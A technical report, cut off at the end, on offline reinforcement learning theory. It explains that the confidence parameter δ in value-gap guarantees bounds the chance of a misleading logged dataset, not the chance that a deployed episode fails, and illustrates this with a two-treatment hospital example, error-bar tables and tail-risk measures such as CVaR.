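# The confidence level in offline reinforcement learning guarantees and the chance that a deployed episode fails

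## Learning from logged data, and the two places where chance enters

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns how to make decisions from records of past decisions, such as hospital files, driving logs or customer behaviour, without trying anything new. Most of the guarantees proved for its methods include the phrase "with probability at least 1−δ", where δ (delta) is a small number such as 0.05. Here δ limits the chance of having collected misleading records. If the policy is for treating patients, the guarantee concerns an average over patients, and a reader could easily mistake 0.05 for the chance that a treatment goes wrong.

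### Episodes, policies and logs

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes a state (a patient's vital signs, say), chooses an action (a drug), receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run of this process, such as the whole treatment of one patient. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or the probability of choosing each of several actions.

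The return of an episode is its total reward. Two patients under the same policy can have very different returns, because bodies respond differently to the same drug. The value of a policy is the average return over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. With τ for an episode, G(τ) for its return and π for the policy,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)].$$

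The subscript means that the average is over episodes in which π makes the decisions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines the same quantity as the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, where each step draws an action from the policy and then the next state from the environment. Some authors also shrink later rewards, which makes no difference to anything below.

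Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn online, by trying actions and observing the results, which is harmless in a simulator. As Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, accurate simulators of human patients or students are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real people will make its worst decisions early, when it has the least data. Offline learning avoids this by starting from a logged dataset D of past episodes. The rule that chose the actions in the log is called the behaviour policy. In a hospital, it would be the doctors' prescribing habits.

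Theorists differ in how much they assume about the log. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, assume it consists of independent records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Jin and colleagues assume less. They let the experimenter choose actions in any way, even changing the rule between episodes in response to earlier results. They require only that, given the state and the chosen action, the reward and next state come from the same environment in which the learned policy will later operate.

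The usual measure of a learned policy π is its value gap, V(π\*) − V(π), where π\* is the best possible policy. ε (epsilon) is the largest gap a guarantee allows. Both are amounts of reward.

The value gap a learner can reach depends on both the amount of data and its coverage, meaning how often the log contains the states and actions that a good policy would lead to. Jin and colleagues explain that an inferior action with few records may have done well by luck, and an algorithm that trusts the raw averages will then prefer it. The standard remedy is pessimism, which subtracts an error bar from each estimate before comparing them. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by C\*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the log does. It shows that, for problems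 with a single decision, a pessimistic learner with N records has a value gap of order √(C\*/N), leaving out logarithmic factors. A log made by experts who follow the best policy has C\* = 1, and C\* grows as the best actions become rarer in the data.

### Probably, approximately

The form of the guarantee predates offline reinforcement learning and comes from a different problem, learning to recognise a concept from random examples. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, used an urn to explain what kind of success is possible in that problem. The urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types. A learner draws some marbles at random and wants the sample to include every type, except perhaps rare types that together make up less than 1% of the urn. No sample size makes this certain, since the learner could draw the same type every time. But Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws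 are enough to push the chance of failure below 1/h when the missing types may account for up to 1/h of the urn. With ten types and h = 100, that is fewer than 3,000 draws.

One hundredth appears twice in this result, as the chance that the sample is unrepresentative and as the share of marbles in the urn whose type the learner has never seen. Valiant used a single parameter, h, to control both, in the urn example and in the definition of learning, but remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

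Later authors separated the two probabilities. In Servedio's *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the learner must, with probability at least 1−δ, produce a rule whose chance of error on a fresh example is at most ε. Servedio explains that δ is needed because the learner may have poor "luck of the draw" in its training examples, and ε because there may be rare cases that it could rule out only by seeing practically everything. In the model's name, usually shortened to PAC, "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

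Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, extended the (ε, δ) requirement to sequential decisions. The learner can restart from a fixed initial state any number of times and must, with probability at least 1−δ, find a policy whose expected value from that state is within ε of the best. Here ε is an amount of reward, where previously it had been a chance of error. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, systematically studied how much data such results require, with ε as the accuracy parameter and δ as the certainty parameter. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, consolidated the theory for agents that learn while they act. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits them with the adaptation, but Fiechter had stated the (ε, δ) requirement for a policy fifteen years earlier, and Strehl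 and colleagues themselves name Fiechter's proof of efficient learning of this kind as the first.

Strehl and colleagues limit the number of time steps on which an agent follows a policy more than ε short of the best, whenever those steps occur. They contrast this with Valiant's model, in which the learner makes all its mistakes during a learning phase and then produces a finished answer. They call Valiant's a more "off-line" notion. Offline reinforcement learning is closer to Valiant's model in this respect, even though it uses the vocabulary of states and rewards. In an earlier paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (2005), Strehl and Littman describe the general aim as "near-optimal (expected) performance with high probability". The word "expected" is central to the rest of the subject because it refers to average performance, so a single episode can still fail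 when the guarantee holds.

### Data first, patients afterwards

A hospital treats patients under the behaviour policy and keeps the records. Which patients arrived, what they received and how they responded all depended on chance, and this whole process is the data draw. An offline learning algorithm then computes a policy from the dataset, written π_D because a different dataset could have produced a different policy. The policy is then fixed. When new patients arrive, π_D determines their treatment and chance determines how each of them fares. This is the episode draw, and it happens anew for every patient. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this classical arrangement "Learn Once, Deploy As-Is".

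With a subscript on every probability and every average, the guarantee reads

$$\Pr_{D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}[G(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_D}[G(\tau)]\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

A given dataset D determines the policy π_D, which has some average return over all the patients it could ever treat. The gap between that average and the best achievable one is a fixed number, because averaging removes the randomness of individual episodes, and this number is either at most ε or it is not. The outer probability is over the datasets the hospital might have recorded, and δ is the maximum allowed probability that the gap exceeds ε.

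Suppose a hundred hospitals collected data independently in the same way and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five of them would end up with a policy whose gap is larger than ε. A hospital cannot tell from the guarantee whether it has such a policy. If it does, it will use that policy for every later patient and fall short of the best policy by more than ε on average. The other hospitals' policies will be within ε of the best on average. Episodes enter the formula only through the two expectations, so it contains no probability over τ.

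Two results in Kakade's thesis show that δ accounts for the randomness of data collected once. Both concern a learner that can query a simulator at will. In the first, the algorithm queries the simulator, computes a policy and stops. The theorem guarantees that, with probability greater than 1−δ, the policy is within ε of the best from every state. The second result, which Kakade takes from Kearns, Mansour and Ng, concerns an algorithm that never writes down a complete policy. At each state it reaches, it simulates a fresh tree of possible futures, picks an action and discards the tree. Its value is also within ε of the best, but the theorem has no δ. An unlucky tree spoils only one decision, because the next decision gets a new tree. The sampling is therefore part of the episode, and its randomness is included in the average that defines the algorithm's value. A logged dataset is not redrawn,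 so an unlucky one affects the policy for as long as the policy is in use.

A guarantee can also avoid δ by averaging over datasets. Liu and colleagues do this in a result on how many records any learner needs, which requires an expected gap of at most ε, where the expectation includes the data. Their own algorithm adds another source of chance because it outputs a probability distribution over policies, and their bound averages the gap over that distribution. The formula above omits this source by assuming that the same dataset always yields the same policy.

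Ni and colleagues argue that a frozen policy is the wrong goal wherever a system will keep improving after its release. Whether the two draws stay separate depends on the kind of improvement. A policy can adapt to the history of the current episode, for example by trying one drug and switching when the patient responds badly, and still be a fixed rule from histories to actions, set before the first patient arrives. The formula then applies unchanged. But if updates from new patients carry over to later ones, the two draws are no longer separate, because each episode becomes data for the next policy.

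### Two treatments

The rest of this report uses an example in which each patient is one episode with a single decision, the choice between two treatments. "Steady" always returns 0.80. "Fast" returns 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01, where 0 represents a catastrophe. The values are therefore 0.80 for Steady and 0.99 for Fast. The log contains 1,000 patients on each treatment. This is a multi-armed bandit, the simplest of the settings that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse. Each treatment makes up half of the log, so C\* = 2 and coverage is not a problem.

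Suppose the algorithm chooses the treatment with the higher average return in the log. Steady's average is exactly 0.80, so Fast would come out no better only if at least 200 of its 1,000 patients suffered the catastrophe. The expected number is ten, and the probability of 200 or more is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. In practically every log the hospital could have collected, then, the algorithm picks Fast, which is the best policy even though one patient in a hundred suffers the catastrophe under it. The value gap is zero, so the guarantee holds with ε = 0 and a δ too small to matter in practice.

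A typical log contains about ten catastrophes, and only about one log in 23,000 would contain none, so the data do record the harm. But the catastrophes lower Fast's average value very little, so better data would not change the choice. A stricter ε would not change it either. Steady falls short of the best value by 0.19, so giving every patient Steady counts as a failure under a guarantee with any ε below 0.19. The rare logs that make up δ in this example are the ones that lead to Steady, the treatment under which no patient suffers a catastrophe.

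The reward is arguably at fault, since a catastrophe this bad should count for far less than 0. Steady does become the better policy once the reward for a catastrophe drops below −19. At −20, the value of Fast is 0.79, just under Steady's 0.80. But 1,000 patients are then far too few to tell the treatments apart. With a reward of −20, the algorithm picks Steady only if the log contains ten or more catastrophes on Fast, and about 46 logs in 100 contain nine or fewer. So for any ε below 0.01, the same algorithm with the same amount of data could not support a δ smaller than about 0.46.

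## Where δ enters a pessimistic offline bound

The learner in the two-treatment example compared raw averages. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse, subtracts an error bar from each estimate before comparing them, and it also handles episodes with several decisions. The proof of its bound uses δ once, in a statement about the logged dataset.

### The algorithm

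Each episode has H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H. The log contains K episodes. The algorithm works backward from the last step to the first, because the value of an early action depends on what the policy does afterwards.

Suppose it has finished step h+1 and has an estimate V̂ₕ₊₁(x′) of the reward still to come from each state x′. For step h it needs, for every state x and action a, the average of the immediate reward plus that estimate at the next state:

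$$(\mathbb{B}_h\widehat V_{h+1})(x,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_h+\widehat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\;\big|\;s_h=x,\ a_h=a\,\big].$$

The usual name for this quantity is the Bellman backup. The average is over the environment's response to action a in state x, and the algorithm does not know the probabilities of the possible responses. It therefore does the following at each step h:

1. It estimates the backup from the log. In the simplest case it takes all records with action a in state x at step h and averages the reward plus V̂ₕ₊₁ at the next state. The estimate is written 𝔹̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁.
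2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(x, a), which is large where the log has few relevant records.
3. It truncates the result to the range from 0 to H−h+1, since the remaining reward cannot lie outside that range. This gives Q̂ₕ(x, a).
4. In each state it selects the action with the highest Q̂ₕ. These selections are the learned policy for step h.
5. It stores the highest value in each state as V̂ₕ(x) and moves one step back.

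After H rounds the algorithm has a complete policy π_D and stops. No new patient has arrived yet.

### The good event

The penalty has to be large enough to cover the estimation error. Write eₕ(x, a) for the estimated backup minus the true one. Jin and colleagues call Γ an uncertainty quantifier if the event

$$\mathcal{E}=\big\{\,|e_h(x,a)|\le\Gamma_h(x,a)\ \text{ for all } h,x,a\,\big\}$$

satisfies

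$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(\mathcal{E})\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The paper writes ξ where this text has δ. It defines ℙ_D as the joint distribution of the data-collecting process, so the probability is over the draw of the data.

𝓔 is therefore a set of datasets, often called the good event. Once the dataset is given, the estimated backup and the penalty are known, fixed functions. The true backup is also fixed, but unknown. So the inequality either holds everywhere or fails somewhere, regardless of what happens to future patients.

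The words "for all" make this condition demanding. A single estimate outside its error bar, for one action in one state at one step, puts the dataset outside 𝓔. The condition has to cover every estimate because the algorithm searches for high ones, so it is likely to find any that are far too high.

### From the good event to the value gap

Let ιₕ(x, a) be the true backup minus Q̂ₕ(x, a), the amount by which the algorithm has underestimated an action. Jin and colleagues show that the value gap splits exactly into three sums, whatever the starting state:

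$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_D)=\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\langle\widehat Q_h,\ \pi^*_h-\pi_{D,h}\rangle\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

The angle brackets denote the difference in average Q̂ₕ between the actions π\* selects in a state and those π_D selects there.

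The derivation adds and subtracts the algorithm's own estimate V̂₁, which splits the gap into the sum of V(π\*) − V̂₁ and V̂₁ − V(π_D). V̂₁ differs from the true value of π_D only because the algorithm used Q̂ₕ instead of the true backup at each step. Adding up these discrepancies along an episode under π_D gives the spurious-correlation sum. The same calculation along the episodes of the best policy gives the intrinsic-uncertainty sum plus the optimisation error, a correction needed because the best policy does not always select the action with the highest Q̂ₕ. This error is never positive, since π_D selects that action in every state.

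Spurious correlation is the hard part because π_D and the estimation errors come from the same log. If the policy were chosen without looking at the data, the errors of unbiased estimates would average to zero over repeated data draws. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly zero, and the log has one record of each, with standard normal noise. The highest record will be about 1.5 on average. A learner that picks the action with the highest raw average will overestimate its value by that amount. The intrinsic-uncertainty sum does not have this problem, because π\* depends on the environment and does not change with the data.

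Pessimism removes the spurious-correlation sum by making every ιₕ non-negative. On the good event, each ιₕ(x, a) lies between 0 and 2Γₕ(x, a).

For the lower bound, suppose first that truncation raised a negative number to zero. Then Q̂ₕ is 0 and the true backup, an average of non-negative quantities, cannot be below it. Otherwise Q̂ₕ is at most the estimated backup minus Γₕ. On the good event the estimated backup is at most Γₕ above the true one, so Q̂ₕ does not exceed the true backup. For the upper bound, the estimated backup could also be too low by Γₕ, and the algorithm then subtracts another Γₕ, so the total underestimate is at most 2Γₕ. (The ceiling of H−h+1 causes no trouble, because on the good event the penalised estimate is already below it.)

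With every ιₕ non-negative, the spurious-correlation sum, which carries a minus sign, cannot be positive. Only the intrinsic-uncertainty sum is left, and it is at most twice the average penalty along the best policy's path. So on the good event

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_D)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Gamma_h\Big].$$

The same inequalities make V̂₁ a lower bound on the value of π_D, which is how it can serve as a certificate.

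### The one use of δ

Of these steps, only the claim that ℙ_D(𝓔) ≥ 1−δ uses δ. The three-part identity holds for every dataset, and the bounds on ιₕ follow by arithmetic for any fixed dataset in 𝓔.

The expectations that remain after that point are averages over episodes with the dataset held fixed. Jin and colleagues note beside the theorem that the expectation under π\* treats Γ as a fixed function, even though the algorithm computed Γ from the data. The expectation under π_D is an average over new patients receiving the learned policy. Every line of the proof after the definition of 𝓔 relates one average over episodes to another. None limits how far a single episode may fall below its average, so a patient can do badly under π_D even when the dataset is good.

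When the good event does not occur, the theorem gives no bound on the gap, which could be as large as H, the largest possible return. The gap could also be zero, since a log that produces one faulty error bar may still lead to the best policy. So δ is an upper limit on the chance that the gap exceeds the bound, and the actual chance may be far smaller.

The theorem can be turned into a statement about the average gap over all possible datasets. On the good event the gap is at most twice the average total penalty, and otherwise it is at most H, so

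$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_D)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\,2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Gamma_h\Big]\Big]+\delta H.$$

Here the δ term is an amount of reward, the loss from the bad logs averaged over all logs. V is still an average over episodes.

### The linear case

So far Γ has been any penalty that satisfies the definition. Jin and colleagues construct one for linear Markov decision processes, in which a known list of d features φ(x, a) describes each state and action, and both the average reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The algorithm estimates the backup by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small term that keeps the coefficients from growing large. The penalty is

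$$\Gamma_h(x,a)=\beta\,\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(x,a)},\qquad \beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\delta)}.$$

Λₕ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records at step h, and c is a constant. If there are finitely many states and actions, and one feature for each state-action pair, the square root equals 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times the pair occurs in the log at that step. The penalty therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as an ordinary error bar does.

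With probability at least 1−δ over the data draw, the value gap is then at most 2β times the sum over steps of the average of that square root under the best policy. δ appears only in β, inside a logarithm under a square root. With d = 10, H = 10 and K = 1,000, dividing δ by 50,000, from 0.05 to 0.000001, increases β by only about 31%.

The logarithm comes from the way random errors average out. For a fixed function V, each record's deviation is the reward plus V at the next state, minus the true backup of V. This deviation has mean zero given everything earlier in the log, even if the doctors changed their prescribing habits in response to earlier results. The probability that the weighted sum of these deviations exceeds a threshold falls so quickly as the threshold rises that a failure chance of δ′ requires only a term of order log(1/δ′).

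But V̂ₕ₊₁ is not fixed in advance, because the algorithm computes it from the same log. Jin and colleagues therefore choose a finite collection of N functions, spaced closely enough that V̂ₕ₊₁ is always near one of them, and allow each a failure chance of δ/(HN). The total over N functions and H steps is then at most δ. N can be enormous, but β depends only on its logarithm, which grows roughly as d². This is why β contains a factor d. In a variant of the algorithm, each step uses a separate portion of the log, so V̂ₕ₊₁ no longer depends on the records that estimate its backup. This reduces the factor d to √d, apart from logarithms, but each estimate uses K/H episodes instead of K.

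A bound in terms of K alone also requires the log to cover the best policy's path well enough. Jin and colleagues assume that it does so with probability at least 1−δ/2 and allow the other δ/2 for the good event to fail, with both probabilities taken over the draw of the data. The resulting gap is of order d^{3/2}H²√(log(4dHK/δ)/K).

The paper's lower bound on what any algorithm can achieve contains no δ. For every algorithm, there is a linear problem and a way of collecting data for which the value gap, divided by the sum of average square roots in the upper bound, is at least a constant on average over datasets. This matches the upper bound except for β and constants, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

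The problems used to prove the lower bound also show how weakly the value gap is related to the outcome of a single episode. The first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward, so the return is either H−1 or 0. Jin and colleagues keep the probability of reaching the rewarding state between 1/4 and 3/4 for every action. An algorithm that finds the best action therefore has a value gap of zero but still gets a return of 0 in at least a quarter of its episodes.

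### Other offline guarantees

Jiang and Xie survey methods for problems with too many states to list, and the main results they state for learned policies have the same probabilistic form. In one of them the learner has a finite set Π of candidate policies and a finite set 𝓕 of candidate value functions. For each policy it keeps every value function that fits the log well enough and scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these assigns to it. It then picks the policy with the highest score. With n records, this policy π_D satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

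$$V(\pi_{\rm cp})-V(\pi_D)\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here π_cp is any candidate policy chosen for comparison, V_max is the largest possible return, γ < 1 is the factor by which each later reward shrinks, and C measures how well the log covers π_cp. The symbol ≲ leaves out constants. The good event, which again concerns the log, is that the learner kept the true value function for every candidate policy. Jiang and Xie give a bound of the same form, also with probability at least 1−δ, for a learner that uses its estimates without pessimism, but C must then be the worst coverage over all candidate policies.

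Their analysis of pessimistic value iteration assumes that every error bar is valid, which happens with high probability, and ends with a bound of twice the average penalty under the comparison policy. For importance sampling, which estimates the value of one given policy by reweighting logged episodes, the error is of order V_max√(A^H log(1/δ)/n). Here n is the number of episodes, and A is the largest ratio of the given policy's probability of taking an action to the behaviour policy's. A^H can grow exponentially with episode length, while δ again enters only through a logarithm. All of these bounds hold with high probability over the data draw, not on average over datasets.

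Another method in the survey learns a model of the environment. It keeps all models that fit the log almost as well as the best-fitting one, and chooses the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of them. The method takes the worst case over models, but the value under each model is still an average over episodes. A policy that can cause a catastrophe therefore scores well as long as the catastrophe is rare enough under every model the method kept.

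One of the more computationally practical algorithms in the survey produces a long series of policies and outputs a mixture, which picks one of them at random at the start of each episode. The mixture's value is the average of the policies' values. The random choice is part of the episode draw because it happens again for every patient. The bound applies only to the average, so a patient may still get a policy that is worse than average.

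For problems with one decision per patient, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, score each policy π by its estimated value minus a penalty R(π). The good event is that R(π) is at least as large as the estimation error for all candidate policies at once, where the earlier event covered all states and actions. It holds with high probability. They build R(π) from the estimated variance of the value estimate, which describes how much the estimate would change from one log to another. This variance shrinks as the log grows, but more records do not reduce how much patients' outcomes differ under a fixed policy. The value in their bound is again the expected reward over future patients.

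### Error bars for the two treatments

In the running example an error bar takes one line to compute. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie use as their starting point, applies to n independent numbers between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ, their average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean. With two treatments, each gets half of δ, so the error bar becomes

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad n=1{,}000.$$

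For δ = 0.05, b is √(ln 80 / 2,000), or about 0.047, and for δ = 0.000001 it is about 0.087. The good event is that both averages in the log are within b of the true values, 0.80 for Steady and 0.99 for Fast. The table shows the pessimistic scores for a typical log, with ten catastrophes among the 1,000 patients on Fast.

| δ | Error bar b | Score of Fast | Score of Steady | Guaranteed gap 2b | Choice | Catastrophes under the chosen policy |
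|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.943 | 0.753 | 0.094 | Fast | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.087 | 0.903 | 0.713 | 0.174 | Fast | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.105 | 0.885 | 0.695 | 0.210 | Fast | 1 in 100 |

The learner picks Fast on every log in the good event. Even if Fast's average falls below its true value by the full error bar, it is still 0.943 with the first value of δ and 0.903 with the second, while Steady's average is exactly 0.80. Both treatments have the same number of records, so their penalties are equal and cancel when the learner compares them. The learner therefore makes the same choice it would make from the raw averages, and changing δ does not affect that choice.

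The true gap is zero in every row, but the guaranteed gap grows as δ falls because the error bars widen. In the last row, the guaranteed gap exceeds 0.19, the amount by which Steady falls short of Fast, so the general bound alone would no longer exclude Steady. Averaged over datasets, the guaranteed gap is 0.094 + 0.05 = 0.144 with the first value of δ and 0.174 with the second, so the smaller δ gives the weaker average bound.

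Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative here. At δ = 0.05, the log falls outside the good event only if it contains at least 57 catastrophes, when the expected number is ten, and the probability of that is below 10⁻²⁴. The actual chance of a misleading log is therefore far below the 5% that δ allows, while the catastrophe happens to one patient in a hundred.

A smaller δ can change the choice when the log has far more records of one treatment than the other. Suppose that only 50 patients had received Fast and 1,000 had received Steady. In about 60 logs out of 100, none of the 50 suffers the catastrophe, and Fast's average is 1. At δ = 0.05, Fast's error bar is 0.209, so it scores 0.791 and beats Steady's 0.753. At δ = 0.000001, its error bar is 0.390, so it scores 0.610 and loses to Steady's 0.713. With the stricter δ, the learner chooses the treatment without catastrophes, but it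 does so because Fast has few records, since the log contains no catastrophes. It would also reject a completely harmless treatment with only 50 records. Once the hospital has 1,000 records on Fast, including ten catastrophes, the learner chooses Fast at the same strict δ.

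## What is still left to chance once the policy is fixed

Once the pessimistic learner has settled on Fast, the data draw is over, but each new patient's return is still random.

### Means, quantiles and tails

Under a fixed policy π, returns have a distribution, which the function

$$F_\pi(x)=\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}[\,G(\tau)\le x\,]$$

describes completely. The value V(π) is its mean, and very different distributions can have the same mean. Steady always returns 0.80. A treatment that returns 1 for four patients in five and 0 for the fifth also has a value of 0.80. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a value of 0.80 is compatible with any catastrophe rate from 0 to 20%. Even the upper limit of 20% depends on knowing the highest possible return and how much reward a catastrophe costs, and a value gap yields no bound on catastrophes without assumptions of this kind.

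Two quantities describe the lower tail more directly. The quantile at level u is the smallest return x such that at least a share u of episodes return x or less:

$$q_u(\pi)=\inf\{x:\ F_\pi(x)\ge u\}.$$

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share u of episodes. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, define it for losses as an average of quantiles. For returns, where the worst outcomes are the lowest, their definition becomes

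$$\mathrm{CVaR}_u(\pi)=\frac1u\int_0^u q_v(\pi)\,dv.$$

(Many papers write α for the level. Here α is reserved for a limit on the failure probability.)

| Level u | Quantile of Fast | CVaR of Fast | CVaR of Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Fast's quantile jumps from the worst possible return to the best just above the 1% level, so a hospital that looked only at the 5% quantile could not distinguish Fast from a harmless treatment. CVaR changes gradually. Steady has the higher CVaR below the 5% level, and Fast does above it. The treatments tie at exactly 5%, because the worst five patients in a hundred on Fast are one catastrophe and four full successes, which average 0.80. CVaR measures reward, and a hospital can't tell from a CVaR of 0.80 whether anyone suffers a catastrophe,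 so the failure probability has to be stated separately. For the policy learned from dataset D, that probability is p(D), which is 0.01 whenever the learner picks Fast.

CVaR is also commonly defined by a shorter formula, the mean return given that the return is at or below the quantile. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition. It agrees with the integral when returns vary continuously, but not for Fast. At the 5% level, Fast's quantile is 1 and every patient's return is at or below it, so the formula gives the plain average, 0.99.

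### Why the error bar is no substitute

The penalty that a pessimistic learner subtracts from its estimates measures how little data there is, so it doesn't make the learner cautious about bad outcomes in general. Researchers call uncertainty from limited data epistemic and uncertainty from the randomness of the environment itself aleatoric. At δ = 0.05, the error bar for each treatment shrinks from 0.047 with 1,000 patients to 0.00047 with ten million, but Fast still causes a catastrophe in one patient in a hundred.

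Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a related confusion. Many papers present the standard error or confidence interval of an average score as a measure of how much results vary, although both shrink as more results are collected and the spread of the results does not.

A large log does not always remove the penalty. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) point out in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic uncertainty persists in large datasets if the behaviour policy avoids certain actions. For example, an operator who always replaces machines early leaves few records of worn ones. The penalty on running a worn machine then stays high, even if worn machines are perfectly safe.

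Löhr and colleagues built a small driving task to show how the two kinds of uncertainty differ in their effects. An agent uses a fixed log to plan a route across a grid. The short route crosses three hazardous cells, and an agent that takes it crashes on about 27% of drives but still earns a higher average reward than on a safe detour. The log has k observations of each hazardous cell and plenty of data on the others. An agent that maximises average reward under the estimated crash probabilities takes the short route at every k. A second agent optimises CVaR under the same estimates. It takes the detour once the danger is evident in the log, but while the log contains no crash, it estimates the crash probability as zero and takes the short route. A third agent optimises CVaR against the worst crash probabilities that are plausible given the log, and it never crashed at any k.

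They did not test the remaining combination, the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning, which uses the worst plausible probabilities but still averages over outcomes. They note that rules of this type may accept a severe but known risk. Such an agent would take the short route once it had enough records of the hazards.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, handle both kinds of uncertainty with a single risk measure. Their algorithm, 1R2R, first trains several models of the environment on the log. For each state and action it draws possible next states from all the models together, makes the bad ones more likely, as CVaR prescribes, and trains the policy on the result. Suppose each model predicts the next state with noise of variance σ_A², and the models' average predictions differ from one another with variance σ_E². If the value changes linearly with the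 state, at rate K, the variance of the next state's value is K²(σ_A² + σ_E²), and at the 10% level

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}\approx \bar V-1.75\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2},$$

where V̄ is the average value. With good coverage, more data drives σ_E towards zero but leaves σ_A unchanged. The deduction therefore levels off at 1.75|K|σ_A, where a purely epistemic penalty would vanish.

In one experiment with 1R2R, an agent has to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. The logged data comes from a policy that acts at random. The comparison includes RAMBO, which trains on pessimistic model predictions but maximises the average return, and two reduced versions of 1R2R. One has no risk measure, and the other uses a single model, so it cannot measure disagreement between models. Scores are on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

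| Method | Average return | Average of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | 99.7 | 31.4 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 |

Almost all the improvement in the tail comes from aversion to the random exchange rate, since the single-model version keeps most of it. This improvement comes with an average return about a fifth lower. But the trade-off depends on the task. In a simulation of HIV treatment, RAMBO and 1R2R scored nearly the same on both measures, with averages of 73.3 and 73.5 and tails of 52.5 and 53.9. The results are averaged over only five training runs. Rigter and colleagues also tuned 1R2R and most of its competitors by trying their policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do with patients.

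A learner that optimizes for tail outcomes can still have an unlucky log. Suppose the hospital estimates CVaR at the 2% level from its records and picks the treatment with the higher estimate. Fast's estimate falls below Steady's 0.80 only if the log contains at least five catastrophes among the 1,000 patients on Fast. About 3% of logs contain fewer, and a hospital with one of those would have no reason to prefer Steady. That 3% is a probability over the data draw, like δ, even though CVaR describes the episode draw.

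### Ten expected failures

Suppose the hospital now treats 1,000 patients under its learned policy. Consider two ways in which failures could come about:

- *Independent failures.* Every log leads to a policy with p(D) = 0.01, and one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. Fast is an example.
- *A shared failure.* With probability 99%, the log leads to a policy that never fails. With probability 1%, it leads to a policy that always fails.

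| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 20 failures | 0.15% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Expected failures if the hospital stops at the first | 1 | 0.01 |

Before anyone has collected data, each patient's chance of failure is 1% in both cases. The difference appears only when many patients receive the same policy. For N patients whose outcomes are independent once the policy is fixed, with p̄ as the average of p(D) over datasets, the number of failures has variance

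$$N\bar p(1-\bar p)+N(N-1)\,\mathrm{Var}_D\big(p(D)\big).$$

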